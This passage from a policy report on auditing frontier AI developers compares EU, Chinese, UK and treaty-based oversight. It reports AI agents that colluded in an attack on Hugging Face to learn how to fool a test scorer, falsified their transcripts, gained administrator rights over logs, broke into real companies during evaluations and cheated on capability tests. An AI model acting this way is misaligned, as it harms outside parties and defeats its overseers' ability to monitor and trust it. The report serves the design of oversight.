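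A formal case would raise the question of whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

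The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission can argue that it does not protect a developer whose agent breaks into another company's servers, even if nobody planned the break-in. The Commission can also argue that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development. The companies can reply that an accident is not a real-world test and that Article 55 applies only to models on the market. Both readings are plausible, and the EU's courts may have to choose between them.

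The breadth of the exemption affects outside examination more generally. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the exemption is broad, an AI company could refuse such an evaluation for any model it uses only internally, including one that helps build its successors. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both explicitly cover internal use.

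### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU already requires audits of some technology companies, though not of AI models. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including those on advertising, illegal content and assessing risks to society.

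The platform chooses the auditor. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters audited in the year before or the year after the audit, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It has a right to data, premises and answers from staff. For each duty, its conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative, though it may decline to conclude if the evidence is insufficient. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't, and must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It can redact the public versions, but the Commission gets the full text.

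Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. A third round was due around the end of November 2026. In the first round, Ernst & Young (EY) audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a small specialist company. Several platforms received negative overall opinions, so auditors who depend on a client's fee can still criticize that client. But a negative opinion alone reveals little, because it can rest on one late report or on a failure to protect children.

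One criticism is that the auditors may not be independent, since EY also audits the financial accounts of Google's parent company and of Meta, which the law allows. By the reasoning in the section on auditors' incentives, keeping such a client is worth far more than the fee for one platform audit. Defenders can reply that large audit firms have more to lose from a scandal and that few smaller ones could examine a platform of Google's size. Wikipedia's choice of auditor shows that a specialist can audit a simpler service.

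The Act's standards are a more serious problem for anyone who would copy this model. It requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a phrase also used in the AI Act, but does not define how much reduction is enough. In the first round, auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platforms. They could check that a company had carried out a risk assessment, but had little basis for judging whether its measures protected anyone. Supporters respond that the first round is only a starting point and that repeated audits will produce common benchmarks. This is plausible, because auditors can learn from published reports how others treated the same duty. But as long as platforms write the benchmarks, such an audit resembles the Illinois check on a developer's own framework.

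Some auditors also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, because an opinion could have prejudged the case. This left gaps where the public most wanted an answer. The Commission hasn't depended on the audits for evidence. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over matters including X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, after an investigation it had opened before the first audit began. The audits are probably most useful for routine duties that officials don't have time to check.

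### Security assessments and data audits in China

China's rules give officials a large role in approving AI services but usually let companies decide whether to involve a private assessor. The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in 2023. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state if their services are open to the public and can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

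The assessment procedure comes from 2018 rules on internet services. A company may do the assessment itself or hire a third party, and in either case it submits the report to the internet regulator and the police. Officials review the report and can inspect the company on site, so Chinese law requires outside review by the state but not by a third party.

A February 2024 technical document sets out what the assessment should contain, and a 2025 national standard covers the same topics. The assessor puts at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer. Most of the listed risks concern content, such as material that threatens state power, discriminates or infringes copyright. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that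 CAC officials also put their own questions to companies' models, partly to see how the models handled politically sensitive topics.

Unlike Illinois, China has a passing mark that the company did not set. But a model could pass easily and still help somebody build a weapon or attack a foreign company's servers, because the test mainly covers its answers to single questions. The *Interim Measures* also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only internally. If a service breaks the rules, officials can order corrections and suspend it.

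China's data protection rules offer a closer parallel to a Western audit. The CAC's *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits* took effect on 1 May 2025. An organisation that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must audit its compliance at least once every two years, but can use its own staff. An outside auditor is compulsory only if officials demand one. They can do this if they find serious risks, if the processing may harm many people's rights, or after a leak affecting more than a million people, or 100,000 if the data is sensitive.

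In such a case the organisation hires and pays the auditor, sends officials the report and corrects the problems they identify. The same auditor may not examine it more than three times in a row. An AI company with a popular chatbot could easily pass the 10 million threshold, but its auditor would look at how it handles personal data and would have no reason to test the model for dangerous capabilities. The rules are a useful precedent because under them the Chinese state uses private auditors as an additional tool when an incident makes it doubt a company's own account.

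### Testing without legal powers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. Developers can refuse, delay or limit access, and the institute can't block a release or fine anyone.

This arrangement has sometimes worked better than the EU's. In May 2026 the institute was the only public body in Europe to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the Commission had met the company four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, so the comparison shows little about what compulsion can achieve, but it suggests that developers value skilled testers who cannot punish them for what they find. The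 institute might lose some of that goodwill if a law made it an enforcer.

Voluntary cooperation has also been unreliable. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not yet let the institute test models before release, months after promising such access at the UK's AI summit. The institute has no obvious remedy if a developer releases a model over its objections.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim that July. By the autumn of 2026, it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would have created an AI authority and required companies that develop or use AI to let accredited third parties audit them. This duty is much wider than any in the American laws on frontier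 developers, since it would have covered an ordinary firm that had bought an AI tool. The government did not support the bill, and bills from individual peers rarely become law without government support.

### Who examines and who can act

| Scheme | Who examines | What triggers it | Who sees the result | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or experts it appoints | Insufficient information, or a suspected systemic risk | The Commission | The Commission, by fine, restriction or recall |
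| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer selects | A new model with systemic risk, unless an exception applies | The developer and the AI Office | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Audit firm the platform hires | Every year | The Commission in full, the public with redactions | The Commission, by fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| China, generative AI services | The company or a third party, then officials | A public service that can influence opinion | The internet regulator and the police | Officials, by correction orders or suspension |
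| China, personal-information audits | The organisation's staff, or an outside auditor if officials demand one | Every two years above 10 million people, or a serious risk or leak | The organisation, and officials if they ordered the audit | The internet regulator and other data protection authorities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers | An agreement with the developer | The institute and the developer, with some results published | The developer |

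## What an auditor needs to see and can establish

Laws usually describe an auditor's access in general terms. Illinois, for example, gives auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Which materials are necessary depends on the claim the auditor has to check. Suppose again that a developer has promised to test each new model for biological risk and to hold back any model that fails.

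### Six kinds of evidence

Written policies show what the developer promised and who has to keep it, but they can't show that anyone followed them. They are the easiest evidence to share, though an unredacted security policy could help a thief.

Staff interviews can fill some of that gap. An engineer may tell the auditor that the biological test ran late, or that managers had already fixed the release date when they saw the result. Interviews also risk revealing confidential information, because staff know about unreleased products. The evidence is weaker if the company chooses whom the auditor interviews.

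Training and incident logs are firmer evidence of when the test ran, on which version of the model, and whether anything went wrong. Records of computing use can also reveal a large training run that the company hasn't mentioned. But training logs contain methods that rivals would want, and incident logs may contain customers' data or describe unfixed weaknesses.

An auditor can check security controls by reading access records and hiring specialists to try to break in. The results can support a claim that outsiders could not easily steal the model. The list of weaknesses the specialists find would be very useful to an attacker, so few people should see it.

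The auditor needs an inventory of every model the developer runs, to check that the developer's safeguards also cover models used only internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July attack came mainly from a research model that existed only inside the company. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed that model. The drawback of sharing an inventory is that it reveals the company's research plans.

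Testing the model itself shows what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Evaluators under the EU's code can get a version with few safety restrictions, but that version would do the most harm if it leaked.

An auditor can assess each item correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that examine a developer's best-controlled product and miss a riskier one, and audits that become misleading when engineers loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool. They therefore want auditors to look at models, computing hardware and governance together.

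Other industries have ways to limit the risk of sharing confidential information. In company mergers, a "clean team" reads the other side's confidential files in a closed room and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. A developer can also issue auditors with monitored laptops or divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Secure hardware might let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

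The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident a reader can be in the result. Their cost estimates are very rough.

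| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What may escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; samples of logs, computing records, safety documents and interviews across departments | Broken policies in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
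| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

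They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

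METR's continuing access at Anthropic goes beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but it falls short of AAL-3 because it excludes the model's architecture.

The Illinois law requires an auditor to state whether the developer substantially complied. An AAL-1 audit can't detect a difference between the developer's documents and its practice, so even a compliance audit needs roughly AAL-2 depth, which the law doesn't specify. The extra cost is modest, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

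### The outside review of the Hugging Face attack

The July attack began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

The original plan was for a single two-day visit. The reviewers first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in their drafts that this data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had also spoken in some depth with nine researchers. The reviewers did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a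 phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood Research explains that the test told agents to exploit a particular weakness in each target program, and the test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An outsider could hardly have established that motive without the transcripts.

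The reviewers also checked whether their data was complete. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

The seven questions OpenAI had agreed to did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the company's safeguards worked or whether its fixes were adequate. The reviewers also could not run the main model or search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to search the training data in this way and to run every model involved.

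Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications the reviewers found were all small and obvious, but the reviewers could not rule out that they had missed more skilful ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the agents' messages for the investigation, agents had also gained administrator rights over a system that held those messages. METR thinks it unlikely that agents deleted anything important.

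Three reviewers could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the reviewers missed for some time, and once overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident it would have detected a lie. An auditor should probably use another developer's model for at least part of such work, though sending a company's transcripts to a rival's model creates a secrecy problem.

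OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It let the reviewers publish 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. But it also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. A law that fixed the scope and the right to publish would reduce this pressure, but auditors would still have long transcripts to read.

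### Tests that harmed real companies

Other tests run by outside evaluators in 2026 did damage. Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, ran simulated hacking exercises for several developers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

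The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have it. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic checked in July, and the two victims it could reach had been unaware of them.

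OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own model had attacked a real website in an Irregular exercise after a similar confusion of names. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* says that Meta also reported a breach. One evaluator's mistakes therefore affected three competing developers.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Spot checks would rarely find anything so uncommon. A reviewer who read 1,000 of Anthropic's runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six bad ones, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. Ordinary security software doesn't solve the problem either, because nearly everything a model does in a hacking exercise looks suspicious.

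The UK AI Security Institute had a different kind of accident, in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access because real attackers have it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The worst case, according to ComplexDiscovery, involved invented identities and attempts to influence volunteers who maintain public software. The institute found no resulting harm. It detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour, much faster than Anthropic and Irregular had.

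An auditor that runs such tests needs security as good as the developer's. Someone has to confirm before each run that the test is sealed off, watch it live and have the authority to stop it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic now makes outside partners meet requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. This is reasonable, but a developer that sets the requirements could use them to keep out a strict auditor, so the regulator should set them when the law requires audits.

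It is unclear who would pay the victims. According to ImmuniWeb, a security company, a California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but courts have not settled whether the evaluator or the developer bears the main duty. Until they do, the audit contract should state who isolates the test, who warns the victims and who compensates them. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed auditors covers catastrophes, so it might not apply to an ordinary break-in.

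Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour for auditors who follow established best practice, which seems better than full liability or complete immunity.

Auditors should also have to report their own accidents. Irregular's account gave no total number of incidents, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that an outsider could not disprove anything in it.

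### How far to trust a test result

Even a safe and well-run test can leave an auditor without a clear answer. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.

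The result depended on how METR scored the cheating. R&D World gives the three figures:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

A simplified example shows why the choice matters so much. A model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success and 57 percent if the tester discards the three attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so the usual rule of counting cheating as failure puts the horizon below the length of these tasks, while the other two rules put it above. Discarding attempts also leaves fewer long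 tasks to measure with, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold on the first figure and above it on the other two. If the framework didn't specify how to score cheating, the developer could choose the rule after seeing the results, and an auditor could truthfully report that it had complied. The auditor should check that the developer fixed its scoring rule in advance, and should also publish the results under other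 reasonable rules.

There is also no agreed pass mark, so even if everyone accepted the figure of 71 hours, they could still disagree about whether a model with that ability is safe to release.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it behaves better, the audit will be too favourable. The Anthropic incidents show that a model can also behave worse, which would make the audit too unfavourable. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but the cases show that a model's belief about its surroundings can affect what it does.

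Results also go out of date quickly. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. Even the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times as long. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A yearly audit is frequent enough for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, but much too slow for the behaviour of a model that engineers adjust every few weeks.

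### Whether there are enough auditors

The few public figures suggest that qualified auditors are scarce. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six people each. Placing one team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, three times as many as in those two teams. The two teams are not the whole supply, since other evaluators' numbers are not public. But 36 is only a rough minimum, because Apollo's team examines only one kind of risk and a full audit would also need specialists in security, biology and governance.

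Auditing is also concentrated in a few organizations. METR and Irregular each work with several developers, so a conflict of interest at either one could affect much of the industry.

Critics of early mandates can argue that compulsory audits would make this worse. Developers would compete for the few specialists, and the rest of the work would go to firms that can complete a checklist but not test a model. Rushed evaluators might cause more accidents, and their methods could become entrenched, as Ziosi and others fear.

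Supporters reply that the profession won't grow without reliable demand, because an auditor can't easily hire and train staff for work that a developer may cancel next year. Mandatory reports would also let auditors learn from each other's methods, which confidential contracts now prevent. American aviation is a precedent. Brundage and colleagues note that the industry's leaders supported compulsory certification in 1926, and that the government tightened the standards considerably decades later, after serious accidents.

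The reply is more convincing for compliance audits than for tests of a model's capabilities. Accountants and security firms already know how to check logs, interview staff and test whether managers followed a procedure, and they could learn the AI-specific parts fairly quickly. But demand alone won't produce a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its capabilities. This is a further reason to start with compliance audits. Auditors have about a year to prepare before the Illinois duty begins. If there are still too few auditors by then, staggering the first audits would be safer than copying the EU code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator.

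## Treaties that check national regulators, from aviation to accounting

The Illinois audit duty will apply to some developers that have no office in Illinois. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the laws of Illinois, California and New York cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act has a similar reach. Neither Illinois nor the EU needed a treaty for this, because a company that wants customers in a large market has to accept its rules.

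This leverage has limits. A developer can stay out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld new multimodal models from the EU. A developer that uses a model only internally may have nothing on sale for a foreign regulator to ban. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people almost anywhere can download them. A company's own government may also forbid it to show its records to a foreign auditor, even if the company wants to comply.

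Separate national audits would also add to the risk of leaks, as separate state audits would. Mutual recognition reduces this risk because a country accepts a check made in another country instead of repeating it. Illinois already allows something similar domestically by letting a developer follow a federal law that the state considers equivalent. But a government will accept foreign checks only if it trusts the foreign regulator.

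A treaty can give it grounds for that trust. States agree on a minimum standard, each state writes it into law and enforces it on its own companies, and an outside body checks how well each state does this. The outside body mostly examines national regulators rather than the companies they oversee.

### Audits of aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. It sets minimum standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control, but national authorities, not ICAO, license airlines and ground them. They also recognise each other's licences. Chinese law, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence if the country that issued it applies standards at least as high as ICAO's.

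Since 1999, ICAO has audited the national authorities. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the method. Auditors work through a list of questions about eight parts of a state's oversight, including its aviation law, the qualifications of its inspectors, its surveillance of airlines and its record of getting safety problems fixed. The edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. A failed question stays open until ICAO has verified the correction.

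The average score of the 159 states audited under the current system rose from 62 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024. States improved most on the qualifications of technical staff, by almost 15 points. They improved least, by 2 points, on resolving safety issues, where their average of 57 percent is also the lowest of the eight areas assessed. An AI treaty body that only read statutes and staff lists would miss a regulator's failure to make companies fix known problems.

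A good result also doesn't necessarily last. When ICAO audited states again, 50 had improved, by 21 points on average, but 39 had got worse, by 15 points on average. ICAO carried out 36 full audits in the three years to the end of 2024, along with smaller checks. At that pace, it would need 16 years to visit every member. In the programme's earlier cycle, which ended in 2010, it made about 40 audits a year. ICAO now chooses states partly by risk, which is a sensible use of few auditors. An AI body could examine every relevant national regulator each year, because only a handful of countries have frontier developers.

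It is hard to say how many lives the audits have saved. Fatal accidents have fallen a long way since the 1970s despite the growth in traffic, but ICAO credits better technology and other measures as well as the audits.

### Restricting airlines because of their regulator

A poor ICAO score carries no penalty, so the pressure to improve comes largely from countries that control access to large markets. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the American regulator, the FAA, began to assess foreign aviation authorities itself. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* covers a country's ability to oversee its airlines rather than individual airlines. It uses ICAO's minimum standards instead of American rules (AviTrader, 2023), so a country can't easily complain that the United States is imposing its own law.

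The FAA publishes each country's rating, which is Category 1 if the country meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. When the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US services but not add new ones. Airlines from a Category 2 country also can't sell seats on their flights through US partners. Bahrain's first rating was Category 1, which opened the US market to its airlines without these limits, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024).

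While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines could not open new US routes, though their American competitors could. The restriction seems unfair to a careful airline whose regulator is lax, but it gives the airline a strong reason to lobby its government for better oversight. A similar rule for AI would give a Canadian developer a reason to want a competent Canadian regulator.

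A country that assesses other countries' regulators also has to treat them fairly. In 2022 the FAA added an informal stage that let countries at risk of a downgrade fix their problems beforehand. Aviation Week's *FAA Eyes Changes Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program* reports that the FAA suspended this policy in August 2024, saying it had confused people, and that the agency planned to consult the public on a replacement.

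Mutual recognition can also break down when the most trusted regulator makes a mistake. Other countries had long relied on the FAA's approval of Boeing aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European officials later insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. An AI treaty should let a country act on an urgent danger before the home regulator agrees that there is one.

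### Shipping and flags of convenience

The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, is responsible for making sure the ship meets the safety rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Since 2016, member states have had to undergo an IMO audit about every seven years. Like ICAO, the IMO examines how a government applies the rules but cannot punish it.

Flag states often leave the technical work to classification societies, private organisations that set engineering rules and survey ships. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, which creates a conflict of interest that AI auditors also face. In 1999 the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany and spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. French courts later held the Italian classification society RINA partly responsible because it had certified the ship as fit to sail.

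The shipowner can also choose the regulator. Many countries register ships that have no real connection to them, an arrangement known as a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. A registry earns fees from each ship, so it has a reason to demand little of owners, and an owner who dislikes one registry can move to another.

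Port inspections compensate for much of this weakness. When a foreign ship docks, local officials can board it and detain it until the owner fixes any serious faults. Groups of countries share the results and publish lists of flags with good and bad records. Ships under a flag with a bad record then face more inspections and costly delays, so a registry that tolerates unsafe ships may lose its better customers. An open registry doesn't have to be lax. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both run open registries, have had good records in European port inspections for years.

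An AI developer could similarly move its legal headquarters to a country with a lenient regulator. Moving its data centres would be harder, but it could rent computing power elsewhere. A country where the developer sells its model could test the model, much as a port inspects visiting ships. But a port inspector can see a rusty hull, while officials who use a model through the internet see only its answers and would need the developer's cooperation to read its training logs. These tests would also miss any model that the developer uses only internally.

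### The American inspectors and the Chinese auditors

The United States took a more direct approach in accounting. The PCAOB, the board that inspects American audit firms, must also inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It examines the firms themselves rather than only assessing whether the foreign regulator is competent, although it can rely on that regulator for part of the work.

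For years, China refused to let foreign regulators inspect auditors' working papers. Its officials objected that the papers might contain state secrets, and Chinese law restricted what firms could hand over. The objection had some basis, because some of the companies involved were state-owned and worked in energy and telecommunications. But the refusal also protected dishonest companies. In 2020 the coffee chain Luckin, whose shares traded in New York, admitted that employees had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

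Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must consider at least once a year whether a foreign authority is preventing complete inspections. If the board decides that one is, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must require companies that use the affected auditors to make extra disclosures in their annual reports. The companies' shares would lose access to US markets after three consecutive years without inspection, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. Congress later cut the period to two years.

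In December 2021 the board found that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were blocking its inspections, which started the countdown to a possible US trading ban for hundreds of companies. On 26 August 2022 the United States and China signed a protocol that allowed the board to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the staff involved. The protocol also partly addressed the secrecy objection. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said inspectors could view certain sensitive items, such as personal information, without taking copies.

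The board then tested the agreement by choosing KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong for inspection without consulting the Chinese government, as TMTPost reports. In December 2022 it announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its finding against China. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* quotes the board as saying that this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) points out, however, that it had taken more than 15 years to secure compliance with basic rules.

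In the first inspection reports, published in May 2023, inspectors judged that seven of the eight audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The eight audits were chosen partly for their risk, so they can't represent the whole profession in China. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records that the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023. In July 2025 the board barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

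The arrangement was still working at the end of 2025. The board had no finding in force against any country, and it published inspection reports dated that December on firms in Hong Kong and mainland China. But the dispute may not be over. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

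The Act worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors, and because the penalty had a set date and was almost automatic. The yearly review also means China has to keep cooperating. These features would be useful in an AI treaty. But two weeks before the protocol, PetroChina, China Life and three other large state-owned companies announced that they would withdraw their shares from New York. They cited the cost of staying listed, but leaving also removed their future audits from American inspection. An AI developer with close ties to its government might make the same choice, and it might be the one other countries most wanted to examine.

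### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for applying the aviation model to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries. To be certified, a country would need laws that meet the standards and a regulator able to enforce them. One possible standard would require countries to license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. The paper suggests covering models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in today's US laws, and adjusting that limit as algorithms improve.

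The organisation would also judge results. Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force as a model. It sets standards against money laundering and checks 11 practical outcomes as well as laws. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but nobody knows how much this has reduced money laundering.

Countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring countries to impose these restrictions in order to be certified themselves. International agreements often fail because punishing a violator is costly and each country would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, a country that didn't punish violators would risk losing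 its own certificate. However, if a large market left the scheme, the remaining countries would have to cut trade with it or weaken the rule, and the scheme might collapse.

The restriction on imports would be very hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a car part, whereas a port official can identify a ship's flag. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Banning only the sale of access to the models would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on a country whose developers sell mainly at home.

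Chips are a better point of control. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) also proposes barring countries without a certified system of AI regulation from importing advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The governments that host those few chip companies could together enforce a ban.

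A ban on chips would put strong pressure on countries that import them, but less on the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States designs the leading chips and is unlikely to deny them to its own developers. It already restricts what China can buy, so offering to lift some restrictions would achieve more than threatening to impose them. China is also developing its own chips, which makes both the threat and the offer less effective over time.

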